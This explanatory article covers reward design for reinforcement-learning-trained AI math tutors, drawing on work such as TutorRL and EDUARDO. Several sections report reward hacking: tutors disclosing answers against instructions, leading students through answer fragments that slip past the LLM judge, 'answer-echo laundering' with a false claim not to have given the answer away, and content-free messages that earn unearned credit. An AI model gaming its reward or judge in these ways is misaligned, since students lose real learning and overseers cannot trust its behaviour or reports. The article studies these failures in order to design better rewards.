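# Reward design for AI tutors: diagnosis, hints and adaptation as well as correct answers

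## How a tutor is trained by reward

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student learn by exchanging written or spoken messages. In earlier systems, specialists wrote the teaching strategy, subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand. Today a developer can build a fluent tutor from a single paragraph of instructions and a large language model, a program that has learnt from a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), describes the open question as having moved from whether developers can build such a tutor to whether it helps students learn and can be trained to teach better. One way to train it is reinforcement learning. The model acts, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of action that earned high rewards more likely. Reward design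 is the choice of what the reward measures.

A student has to solve 5x − 3 − 2x = 9. The x terms combine to 3x, and adding 3 to both sides gives 3x = 12, so x = 4. The student writes 3x = 6 and answers x = 2. He has combined the x terms correctly, but 6 is what he would get by subtracting 3 from 9 instead of adding it. Because he left out the line in between, we cannot tell from his work whether he thinks that subtracting 3 undoes a −3, or knows that it does not and slipped.

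### Why a language model answers

Given this exercise, a general-purpose language model will usually write out the whole solution. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) name two causes that reinforce each other. The text a model first learns from leans heavily towards questions followed directly by answers. Developers then refine the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the language model trains on those predictions. This second stage commonly rates one reply at a time, for its immediate helpfulness. A tutor who asks "what did you do with the −3?" solves nothing in that turn. The question's value appears two or three messages later, after the rating, so the training counts it as a poor reply.

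Developers can try to correct this with instructions, but no instructions cover every judgement a tutor has to make, and small changes in wording can alter the result. They can also train the model to imitate recorded lessons, but there are few good public collections of these. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained on other tutors' dialogues also never meets the situations its own messages create. The paper's alternative is to let the model tutor thousands of times and score what happens.

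### One training cycle

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, for example, built a system that later papers call TutorRL. It uses three language models. The tutor policy, the only model that changes during training, picks the next tutor message from the dialogue so far. It started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulates the student, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judges the dialogues.

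A cycle starts with a mathematics problem that has a single numerical answer. The researchers kept problems that the student model solved in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, which leaves room for improvement and excludes problems far out of the student's reach. At random, either the student opens with an attempt, which may be right, wrong or partly right, or the tutor opens by asking for one. In the algebra example, the opening attempt would be the line 3x = 6. The tutor and student then take turns until the tutor ends the conversation or the dialogue reaches 16 turns. In some versions, the tutor writes a plan before replying, which the student model never receives.

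The software runs eight complete dialogues on the same problem. Both models generate their words partly at random, so the dialogues differ. In one, the tutor may ask the student to check x = 2 in the original equation. In another it may explain how to undo a subtraction, and in a third it may write 3x = 12.

After each dialogue, the student model attempts the problem several more times with the conversation in its context. The solve rate is the share of correct answers, so three out of four gives 0.75. The judge model reads the same conversation and accepts or rejects the tutoring. A formula combines the solve rate and the judge's decision into one score for the whole dialogue.

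The last step updates the tutor policy so that the tutor's words in the better dialogues become more probable and its words in the worse ones less probable. The software masks the student's words during this update so that the tutor policy does not also learn to talk like the student. The updated policy then generates the next dialogues, so the model always learns from its own current behaviour. One pass through the 10,000 training problems, at eight dialogues each, produces 80,000 conversations, which is why the student is a program.

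### How eight scores become an update

A raw score of 0.75 does not show whether a dialogue was good. On an easy problem it may be the worst of the eight, on a hard one the best. Older methods handle this by training an additional network, the critic, to predict what score to expect. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model and which does without the critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the principle: the method judges each output only against its peers for the same prompt. The quantity that carries this comparison is the advantage. For dialogue *i* in a group of *G* dialogues with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G,

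$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" its standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. A positive advantage makes the tutor's words in that dialogue more likely, a negative one less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push.

Suppose that two of the eight dialogues about 5x − 3 − 2x = 9 receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful dialogue gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If only one dialogue had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If four had succeeded, each would have gotten +1. A rare success therefore moves the policy more than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats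 this as a bias of the formula, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. Some researchers leave the division out, but this also removes the extra weight from a single success among many failures, which may be the most instructive dialogue in the batch.

If all eight dialogues earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no training signal about the task, whether the tutor taught well or badly in all of them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this for groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. The advantage also can't distinguish between teaching behaviours that earn the same reward, as patient questioning and blunt telling might. Because each dialogue is compared only with the others in its group, a mediocre one is reinforced whenever the other seven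 are worse.

GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. Clipping caps the benefit from changing the probability of any piece of text too much in one update, and the standard version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model that training started from.

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which messages contributed to it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes outcome supervision, in which every piece of text in an output receives the same advantage. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues apply this to whole conversations and treat all tutor messages alike. If the tutor's third message exposed the error with the −3 and its fifth was confusing, a high final score reinforces both. This misplaced credit should tend to cancel out over many dialogues, since confusing messages also appear in failed conversations, but this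 kind of learning needs a great many samples. The alternative is process supervision, which scores intermediate steps and credits each piece of text with the normalised rewards of the steps that follow. In tutoring, this requires a person or a model to decide what counts as a good intermediate step.

### The student's knowledge is out of sight

In reinforcement learning, the tutor takes an action (its next message) in a state. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues define the state as the dialogue so far. Macina and colleagues instead describe tutoring as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of decisions with access to only part of the state. Their full state consists of the problem, its reference solution, the dialogue, and the student's cognitive state, meaning prior knowledge and particular misconceptions. The tutor receives only the problem and the dialogue,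 so it has to solve the problem itself and diagnose the student, which means inferring from the student's messages what he knows and why he went wrong.

A tutor's message both probes the student's knowledge and changes it. Asking how the student got from 9 to 6 is mostly a probe, though he may notice the mistake while explaining the step. Saying "Add 3 to both sides" is almost entirely an attempt to change what he knows. He will probably write 3x = 12 next, and the tutor will not know whether he understood the step or just followed the instruction. Asking him to put x = 2 back into the equation does some of both. The left side comes to 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 instead of 9, so he learns that something is wrong, and how he repairs it is evidence about the cause. A tutor that only tries to change the student's knowledge may get to x = 4 quickly without learning what he believed about the −3.

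Training does not change the simulated student model, which keeps no memory from one dialogue to the next. Macina and colleagues define its "knowledge" during a conversation as whatever the text in its context enables it to do. Without that text, the student performs as it did before, including on 3x = 6. Separate evidence is needed to show how well such a student represents a person.

### How much help to give

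In 2007 Koedinger and Aleven, who ran experiments with computer programs called Cognitive Tutors, named the central difficulty the assistance dilemma. A student given too little help struggles and gets nowhere, but one given too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. They did not expect either side to win the old debate between direct instruction and discovery. *Assistance dilemma*, a reference page from the learning-science centre LearnLab, reprints a passage in which they say that the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows relative to that goal. "Look again at the 6" may be all that a careless student needs, but it is useless to one who has never learnt to undo a subtraction. A reward that always favours less help, or always favours more, will therefore be wrong for one of these two students.

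Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the early twentieth century, gave the usual description of where help is worth giving. His zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with guidance from an adult or with more capable peers. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, reports that Vygotsky observed that two children who do equally well alone may differ in how far they get with help, and that he thought the assisted level was more relevant to instruction. For example, two students may both write 3x = 6 on a test, but one may need only a single question to reach 3x = 12, while the other may need a lesson on equations.

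Scaffolding is temporary help inside that zone that lets a student do a step they could not yet do alone. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term to describe how a tutor helped a child build a wooden pyramid, a task "beyond his unassisted efforts". In Pea's account, the helper tacitly assesses what the child can do and withdraws support once the child manages alone. Pea also complains that the term has spread to cover almost any support. The same complaint applies to work on AI tutors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues explain scaffolding as engaging the student through questions, hints and nudges. They don't mention withdrawing support, so a tutor can score well on their definition without ever doing so.

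### What the reward can stand for

A tutor is meant to help people learn, which takes weeks. Developers cannot wait that long to score the tens of thousands of dialogues in a training run, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the actual goal. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve that goal, or harms it. It involves no intent by the model. An update strengthens whatever behavior earned the higher score, so if telling the student that x = 4 raises the solve rate, the update strengthens that behavior.

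Some proxies are simple to compute, such as whether a final number matches the known answer. Developers can't check whether a hint was suitable in the same way, so they use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score a dialogue against written criteria. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues prompt theirs with two sets of criteria, one on whether the tutor gave the solution away and one on helpfulness. They sample two verdicts on each and accept a dialogue only if all the verdicts are favourable. Such automated feedback costs far less than human ratings, but Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, warns that it can be hard to interpret and may generalise poorly. Adak and colleagues add that the judge and the simulated student are part of the training method rather than neutral instruments. An error in either affects what the tutor learns.

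The easiest outcome to reward is a correct answer immediately after the dialogue, such as x = 4 for the equation the student has just discussed. A program can check this exactly with almost no computation. But the answer is the same whether the student worked it out or copied it from the tutor's last message.

Good tutor conduct is distinct from the student's result, and a judge can score it without looking at that result. The judge checks whether the tutor asked about the 6 before correcting it, whether its statements were true, and whether it left the student something to do. Good conduct and a good result can each occur without the other. A tutor that announces 3x = 12 gets the right answer with poor conduct, while one that asks a series of well-phrased questions may leave the student as confused as before. Adak and colleagues point out that a Socratic tutor, which teaches by questioning,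 can keep to its style or to a limit on help without this being evidence that the learner benefits.

Another measure is how the student later does on a new problem without the tutor. Suppose the new problem is 6x − 5 − 2x = 15. If he now undoes a subtraction correctly, he will write 4x = 20 and answer x = 5, but if he still makes the old error, he will write 4x = 10 and answer 2.5. A memorised "4" won't help him. His performance here provides much more information about him than the solve rate on the tutored equation does, though in a training run "later" means immediately after the dialogue.

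A school would want to know whether the student can still solve such equations weeks later and recognise the same structure in a problem that looks different. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer is the measure of truly learning a topic, and that their reward does not include one. Delaying the test would not help with their simulated student, because it has no lasting memory. Only people can take that test, and their results arrive too late and too rarely to guide each training update.

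## Why correctness-only rewards lead tutors to give the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward the tutor based on how often a student model solves the problem in eight attempts. During these attempts, the student model can see the whole conversation, including everything the tutor wrote. If the tutor wrote "so 3x = 12 and x = 4" at any point, the student model only has to copy that line.

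A hint is a less reliable way to get the same score. Suppose the tutor asks the student who wrote 3x = 6 to put x = 2 back into the equation. The student has to notice that the two sides don't match, find the faulty line and fix it. A small language model playing the student can fail at any of these steps, and then the dialogue gets a low reward. Macina and colleagues argue that the easiest way to raise this reward is to tell the student the answer.

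A tutor that is optimal for a single turn may give the answer away instead of guiding the student step by step, according to the abstract of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*. The paper instead optimises for the long-term goal that the student solves the problem independently. Independence matters as much as the longer horizon. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues already reward whole conversations, but doing so does not discourage a tutor from giving the answer away if a copied answer still counts as success at the end.

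### Training on the solve rate alone

One of their training runs shows what a tutor learns when it is rewarded for correctness alone. The reward was the solve rate plus some small terms for format, with no penalty for bad tutoring. The researchers then tested the tutor on 500 problems it had not seen in training. Gemma3-27B, a model from a different family, judged whether each dialogue revealed the solution.

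Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B tutor raised the student's solve rate by 11.3 percentage points and disclosed the solution in 29.3% of dialogues. After training on the solve rate alone, the gain was 36.2 points and the tutor disclosed the solution in 89.5% of dialogues. The tutor was instructed throughout never to reveal the answer, but training on this reward overrode that instruction.

This happens because training compares the dialogues within each group of eight. A tutor that discloses the answer in 29.3% of dialogues does so in two or three out of eight on average. Those dialogues tend to have the highest solve rates, so they receive positive advantages, and each update makes similar messages more probable. Training therefore only has to reinforce something the tutor already does. About 300 updates, covering only a fifth of the training problems, were enough to produce this effect.

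In one of the resulting dialogues, the problem asks for the sum of all *x* that satisfy (x² − 5x + 5)^(x² + 4x − 60) = 1. In its first message, before the student has written anything, the tutor greets the student, proposes to "break it down together", lists the three cases in which a power can equal 1, solves each one and adds the solutions to get 3.

The student model solves about 25% of such problems alone. Adding 36.2 points brings it to roughly 61%, close to the 66% that the tutor model could solve before training. A tutor can give away only the answers it finds, so this one had nearly reached the limit of that approach. Qwen2.5-72B, an untrained model about ten times its size, did only slightly better, with a gain of 38.7 points. But the small tutor's teaching got worse. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rated the tutors' messages with a scoring model that they kept out of the reward. It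 comes from MathTutorBench, an independent collection of tutoring tests. The small tutor's average score dropped from −0.2 to −2.8 while the solve-rate gain more than tripled.

### A price for rejected dialogues

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the solve rate whenever the judge model objects to the tutoring:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

Here *r*_sol is the solve rate, and *r*_ped is 1 if every verdict on the dialogue is favourable and 0 otherwise. The penalty, λ, is fixed before training. If the judge accepts the dialogue, the bracket is zero and the reward equals the solve rate; otherwise the reward is lower by λ. With λ = 0.5 and a solve rate of 0.75, the reward is 0.75 if the judge accepts the tutoring and 0.25 if it does not.

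The judge's written criteria determine what the penalty discourages. Under the disclosure prompt, the judge must reject a tutor that gives the full answer at the outset, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the solution without involving the student. The tutor may still confirm correct reasoning, correct mistakes and clarify things gradually. The paper's "helpfulness" prompt is mostly about style. Under it, the judge must reject long messages, tutors who do most of the talking, changes of language and unnatural or unfinished text. Neither prompt includes a criterion for whether a hint addressed the student's particular mistake, and the trained tutors were no better than the untrained one at locating mistakes on MathTutorBench.

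The format terms also somewhat affect whether the tutor gives the answer or a hint. The tutor earns 0.1 for ending a dialogue before the turn limit, which is easiest after stating the answer. It loses 0.5 if a message exceeds the length limit, which discourages complete lectures.

### When telling still pays

How large does λ have to be? Some invented numbers make the calculation easy to follow. A tutor that tells gets a solve rate of 0.95, and the judge rejects 90% of its dialogues. A tutor that hints gets a solve rate of only 0.55, but the judge rejects just 10% of its dialogues. Their average rewards are

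$$\text{telling: } 0.95 - 0.9\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{hinting: } 0.55 - 0.1\lambda$$

Without a penalty, telling is ahead by 0.40. Each unit of λ costs the telling tutor 0.8 more than the hinting one, so the two are level at λ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, where both earn 0.50. Below that value telling pays more, and above it hinting does. In general, if *S* is the solve rate and *q* the probability of rejection,

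$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{S_{\text{tell}} - S_{\text{hint}}}{q_{\text{tell}} - q_{\text{hint}}}$$

The denominator is the judge's ability to tell the two kinds of tutoring apart. If the judge misses more disclosures, the penalty has to grow to compensate:

| Telling dialogues that the judge rejects | Penalty λ above which hinting pays more |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 |
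| 10% | none |

In the last row, the judge rejects hinting at least as often as telling, so no penalty can give hinting a higher reward than telling. A developer who sees a tutor disclosing too much may therefore raise λ when the problem is the judge.

Asking for several verdicts, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues do, helps catch more disclosures but also penalizes more good dialogues. If a single verdict on disclosure caught 70% of cases, and verdicts were independent, two would catch 91%. But if each of the four verdicts also wrongly rejected 5% of good dialogues, almost a fifth of the good dialogues would be penalized. In practice, verdicts from one model on the same text are not independent. If the model overlooks a disclosure once, it will probably overlook it again, so the second verdict adds less than the calculation suggests.

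GRPO makes the break-even point sharper because it divides advantages by the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose that in one dialogue the tutor gives the answer away and reaches a solve rate of 1, while in each of the other seven it hints and reaches 0.5. With no penalty, that first dialogue has an advantage of +2.65. If the judge rejects it, a penalty of λ = 0.4 lowers its reward to 0.6, which is still the highest in the group, so its advantage stays at +2.65. With λ = 0.6, its reward is 0.4 and its advantage is −2.65. The size of the lead doesn't affect the advantage here because the group contains only two different rewards. Most real groups contain more than two, so the size of the penalty does matter there, but a small change in λ around the break-even point can still reverse the direction of many updates.

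### The penalty at six settings

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor at each of six values of λ. The last column gives the average from the MathTutorBench scoring model.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that disclose the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
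| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

The largest change comes between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, where disclosure falls by 64 points but the gain in solve rate falls by only 5. Most of the disclosure at λ = 0 was apparently unnecessary even for getting correct answers, unless the tutor merely switched to forms of telling that the judge does not count. At λ = 0.5, the tutor discloses slightly less often than the untrained one and achieves nearly three times its gain. Further reductions in disclosure lower the gain by more per point. From λ = 0.75 to λ = 1.5, disclosure falls by another 5 points and the gain by 4.

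The paper describes λ as a way to control the balance between student success and good tutoring, and identifies λ = 0.75 as a balanced setting. Yet the tutor trained with a heavier penalty, at λ = 1.0, did worse on both measures, with disclosure of 18.4% instead of 10.6% and a slightly lower gain. At λ = 1.25 the gain goes back up to 29.1 points. If each of the 500 test problems produced one dialogue, chance in the test could explain a difference of 4 or 5 points between two disclosure rates, but is unlikely to explain one of almost 8. Unstable training is the more likely cause. The paper lists it as a limitation and gives only one result per setting. Repeating each setting a few times, at the paper's estimate of about $400 a run, would show how much of the variation is noise. Until then, the table is evidence that a penalty greatly reduces disclosure, but not a basis for choosing between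 0.75 and 1.25.

The same λ may also give a different balance in another system. *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2026) kept the penalty at 0.75 but trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons privately before it replies, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some versions also rewarded the quality of the private reasoning. The four trained tutors gained 27.5 to 29.4 points, and 17% to 21% of their responses revealed the answer or a key step. These rates count single responses, so they are not directly comparable with the 10.6% in the table. A dialogue contains several responses, so the share of dialogues with some disclosure was probably higher.

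Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues published their results in November 2025, and their tutor and student models are small by the standards of 2026, which matters because model size affects the incentive to give answers away. In the invented example, telling the student the answer led to a solve rate of 0.95. If the tutor could find only two thirds of the answers, as theirs could, telling might lead to a solve rate of 0.66, and the break-even penalty would drop from 0.5 to about 0.14. A more capable tutor has more correct answers to give away, but it may also give better hints. The break-even penalty could therefore move in either direction, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same as for a model with 7 billion parameters.

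### Disclosure in pieces

A tutor can also do the student's thinking without stating the answer. Suppose it replies to the student's 3x = 6 with "What is 9 + 3?" The student writes 12. The tutor asks "And 12 divided by 3?", and he writes 4. The tutor asked only short questions and the student produced every number, but the tutor decided to add 3 and then divide by 3, and the student needed to learn to make those decisions himself. He may still believe that subtracting 3 undoes a −3.

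Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the tutors they trained with little or no penalty often stated solutions directly or asked about fragments of the answer, such as "2+3=?", even though the tutors' instructions forbade revealing it.

Even the paper's example of good guidance, a dialogue with the λ = 0.75 tutor, gives the answer away. In the problem, someone meant to press the x² key on a calculator but pressed √x and got 9, and the student has to find what the result should have been. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks the student to calculate it. The student says 81. The tutor then says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks what the answer should have been. The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates the student on working it out alone. The answer is also wrong, because the person had entered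 81 and the x² key would have given 81² = 6,561.

Here the solve rate offers some protection, since a student who copies 81 fails the test. If the tutor had announced 6,561 in the same way, the dialogue would have looked just as interactive and could have earned full marks. While developing a later tutor, Macina and colleagues observed the same pattern, in which the tutor tells the student the answer and then asks him to repeat it, and named it answer-echo laundering.

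Rewarding correctness one message at a time invites a similar shortcut. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, score each possible tutor message as

$$s = \lambda\,y + (1 - \lambda)\,r$$

where *y* is the probability, as predicted by a model of student behaviour, that the student's next reply will be correct, and *r* is a rating of the message by GPT-4o against written teaching criteria. Their λ works the other way round from the penalty above: a larger value gives correctness more weight. At λ = 1 the best message would be a question that no student could get wrong, and "What is 9 + 3?" comes close. Scarlatos and colleagues include the rating partly to discourage such oversimplified messages.

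The researchers set λ to 0.5 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of messages, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher score. The predicted chance of a correct reply rose from 0.47 before this stage to 0.65, and the average rating was 9.37 out of 10, close to GPT-4o's 9.40. On these measures, the tutor did not have to sacrifice good teaching to get more correct replies. But the predictor and rater used to evaluate the tutor had also scored its training data, so a weakness in either would affect both training and evaluation. One possible weakness is the rating item that checks whether the tutor refrains from directly providing the final answer. Human tutors passed it in 97% of messages and the untrained Llama model in 94%, so it can do little to distinguish a hint from a fragment of the solution. The rating has to rely on its criteria for identifying the error and giving a strategic hint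 to make that distinction.

Disclosure in pieces also changes the break-even calculation. To the two tutors in the invented example, add one that leads the student through fragments. Its solve rate is 0.85, slightly below that of telling outright, and the judge rejects only 30% of its dialogues because they look like questioning. The average rewards are then:

| Tutor's behaviour | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
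|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling outright | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| Leading through fragments | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Hinting | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

A penalty of λ = 0.5 made telling and hinting earn the same reward. When the tutor can also lead the student through fragments, doing so earns the most at every λ between about 0.17 and 1.5. A developer who watched only the measured disclosure rate would see it fall and might wrongly conclude that the tutor had learned to hint.

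One response is to tell the judge that a question can also give away a step. Macina and colleagues instruct their judge to treat "what do you get when you factor out x?" as if the tutor had performed the step, since the question names the step. They later measured disclosure in 83% of dialogues with *TutorRL-7B*, which eth-nlped released for others to use. This shows how much the definition of disclosure and the judge matter.

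### Taking away the whole reward

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule they call "hard", which gives any dialogue the judge rejects a reward of −λ, whatever its solve rate. Under the ordinary, soft rule, a rejected dialogue loses λ but keeps the reward for its solve rate, so a tutor can still get more reward by giving the answer away.

If rejection does not depend on the solve rate in the invented example, telling earns 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9λ and hinting earns 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.1λ. Even at λ = 0, hinting is far ahead, with 0.495 against 0.095. Fragments earn 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3λ, which beats hinting at λ = 0 but falls behind once λ exceeds 0.5, compared with a threshold of 1.5 under the soft rule. The hard rule makes the tutor less sensitive to the value of λ, but it cannot catch a disclosure that the judge accepts.

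The hard rule also changes what the tutor learns from rejected dialogues. If two rejected dialogues have solve rates of 1 and 0.25, the soft rule gives them different rewards and the update favours the one in which giving the answer away worked better, whereas the hard rule gives both −λ. The drawback is that if the judge rejects all eight dialogues on a difficult problem, they all receive the same reward and the tutor learns nothing from them.

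With λ = 1, the hard rule reduced disclosure to 5.3%, compared with 18.4% under the soft rule. But the solve rate rose by only 12.6 points instead of 24.7, close to the untrained tutor's 11.3. A hard-rule tutor that wrote a private plan before each message gained 20.5 points, with 6.9% disclosure. The corresponding soft-rule tutor, with λ = 1.5, gained 17.0 points and disclosed the answer in 7.4% of dialogues. So the hard rule was clearly worse for student success without planning and slightly better with it. These few results are not enough to establish which rule is better, because the soft-rule results are so irregular.

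When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor to imitate only conversations that their judge had accepted, it disclosed the solution in 36.0% of dialogues, more often than the untrained tutor did. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) uses supervised training only as a first stage for its 7-billion-parameter tutor, then continues with GRPO. Its abstract reports that the two stages together reduced direct disclosure.

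### Withholding too much

If the penalty for disclosing an answer is large compared with the reward for a successful hint, the tutor's safest message is a question that gives no information, such as "What do you think you should do next?" That may be enough for a student who made a slip, but not for one who never learnt to undo a subtraction.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate from the reward in one run and kept only the judge's approval. The tutor disclosed the solution in 3.4% of dialogues and scored 3.9 for teaching, the same as the tutor with λ = 0.75. But its students gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. Correctness is a poor reward by itself, but without it the reward doesn't require the tutor's questions to help the student make progress.

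The most extreme case in their comparison is LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a version of Google's Gemini tuned for teaching, which they did not train themselves. It disclosed the solution in only 0.9% of dialogues and had the highest teaching score, 6.8, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. An earlier model, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, disclosed the solution in 2.6% of dialogues and raised the solve rate by 1.5 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM 2.0 may avoid disclosure too strongly, which would make it less useful to students who need more direct guidance.

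Another possible explanation is that the open-book test rewards whatever the conversation leaves for the student model to use, so a tutor that writes little leaves little to copy, even if its questions were good. The dialogue also stops after 16 turns, possibly before a patient line of questioning reaches the answer. The comparison favoured the trained tutors too, because they were trained on thousands of dialogues with this student model, while LearnLM had no previous exposure to it. A human student who had struggled with LearnLM's questions might have failed this problem and still been better prepared for the next one.

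Later results weaken the part of this defence that concerns the test. Lee and colleagues ran a similar same-problem test on several large models, using the same student model. GPT-5.2 raised the solve rate by 29 points with ordinary tutoring instructions and by 34 with instructions based on a theory of mathematics teaching, and the judge found no disclosure in either case. Macina and colleagues report similar results for two 2026 Gemini models. These disclosed the solution in 5% to 7% of dialogues, and the student achieved 41% to 46% of the possible improvement on the tutored problem, even though the test hid the tutor's messages. A tutor can therefore withhold the answer and still help the student model write down reasoning that leads to it. This makes it more likely that LearnLM's gains were small because the student did not get help it needed.

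A small gain does not always mean that the tutor withheld too much. In the same comparison by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the answer or key steps in 39% of its responses, yet the solve rate rose by only one point. A large gain does not show that the help was good either, since the judge rated only half of GPT-5.2's responses as helpful under the ordinary instructions. The solve rate measures whether the student model solved the tutored problem with the conversation in front of it. Finding out whether LearnLM's students had learnt something that the score missed would require testing them on a different equation without the conversation.

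## Testing what the student can do without the tutor

A stricter test is to give the student a different problem without the tutor's help. Macina and colleagues built this test into the reward of EDUARDO, their name for both a training recipe and the tutors it produces. After each dialogue, the student model attempts a new problem and can see only its own half of the conversation. The student model is the same as in TutorRL, which needed a penalty to offset the reward a tutor gained by telling the student the answer. Macina and colleagues wanted a test on which telling would earn the tutor nothing extra.

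### A new problem and half a conversation

The recipe uses 8,671 pairs of mathematics problems. The tutor and student discuss the first problem in each pair. The second, used only as the test, is a near-transfer variant, with different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure. For 5x − 3 − 2x = 9, a variant would be 6x − 5 − 2x = 15. In one of the actual pairs, the first problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the second is to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50.

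Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants. It then solved each one in a fresh context, without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept a variant only if its answer matched the intended one. They also rejected variants that the student model solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. The average solve rate was 28.9% on the originals and 28.0% on the variants.

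These checks make wrong answer keys and big jumps in difficulty unlikely, but they do little to detect how much of the first solution carries over to the second problem. In the example, 85,085 is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and 34,034 is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17. A student who has merely copied the first list of factors already has four of the five needed for the second.

For the test, the software replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The two sides still alternate, so the student model reads a conversation in the usual format, and a drop in its performance should come from the missing content. The student model then attempts the variant 16 times.

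Suppose the student has turned 3x − 3 = 9 into 3x = 6. If the tutor explains the whole solution and he replies "Thanks, I get it", his notes contain only the error and that reply. If the tutor instead asks "What is 9 + 3?" and "And 12 divided by 3?", they contain only the error, 12 and 4. Neither set of notes helps him solve 6x − 5 − 2x = 15. But if the tutor asks where the 6 came from, and he ends up writing "3 was subtracted, so I undo it by adding 3 to both sides", he can apply the same reasoning to the −5.

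The choice of problem and the mask close off different kinds of telling:

| Test problem | Tutor's messages | Value of a stated answer | Value of a stated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Visible | Student can copy it | Student can follow it |
| Same | Hidden | Only if the student repeated it | Only if the student repeated it |
| New | Visible | None | Student can follow it |
| New | Hidden | None | Only if the student repeated it |

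In the last cell, the tutor can still raise its score by telling. Answer-echo laundering works if the tutor dictates the rule instead of the answer, because the mask does not remove the student's copy of the rule. During development, Macina and colleagues saw a second shortcut, in which the tutor sent messages without content. The student model kept working, and its own attempts helped it in the test, so the tutor received credit for an improvement it had not caused.

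### Turning two solve rates into a gain

A high solve rate on the variant may only mean that the variant is easy for this student. Macina and colleagues therefore give the student model a pre-test, in which it attempts the variant 16 times without any conversation. They run the pre-test before training and store the result. The tutor never sees this result and cannot lower it to make the student's later improvement look larger.

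The reward uses the normalised learning gain, which is the improvement divided by the improvement that was possible. With *p*_pre and *p*_post for the solve rates before and after the dialogue,

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

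If the student model goes from 0.25 to 0.55, it has improved by 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the gain is just the difference, −0.05. Dividing losses by the possible improvement too would produce extreme values for strong students, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would count as −1.

Treating gains and losses differently raises the average slightly. Suppose a student solves a quarter of such problems and a dialogue has no effect on him. By luck, he gets 6 of 16 right in half of the tests and 2 of 16 in the other half. The gains are +0.167 and −0.125, which average +0.02. If he had started by solving half of the problems, similar luck (10 or 6 right out of 16) would average +0.06. Small positive gains are therefore weak evidence of teaching.

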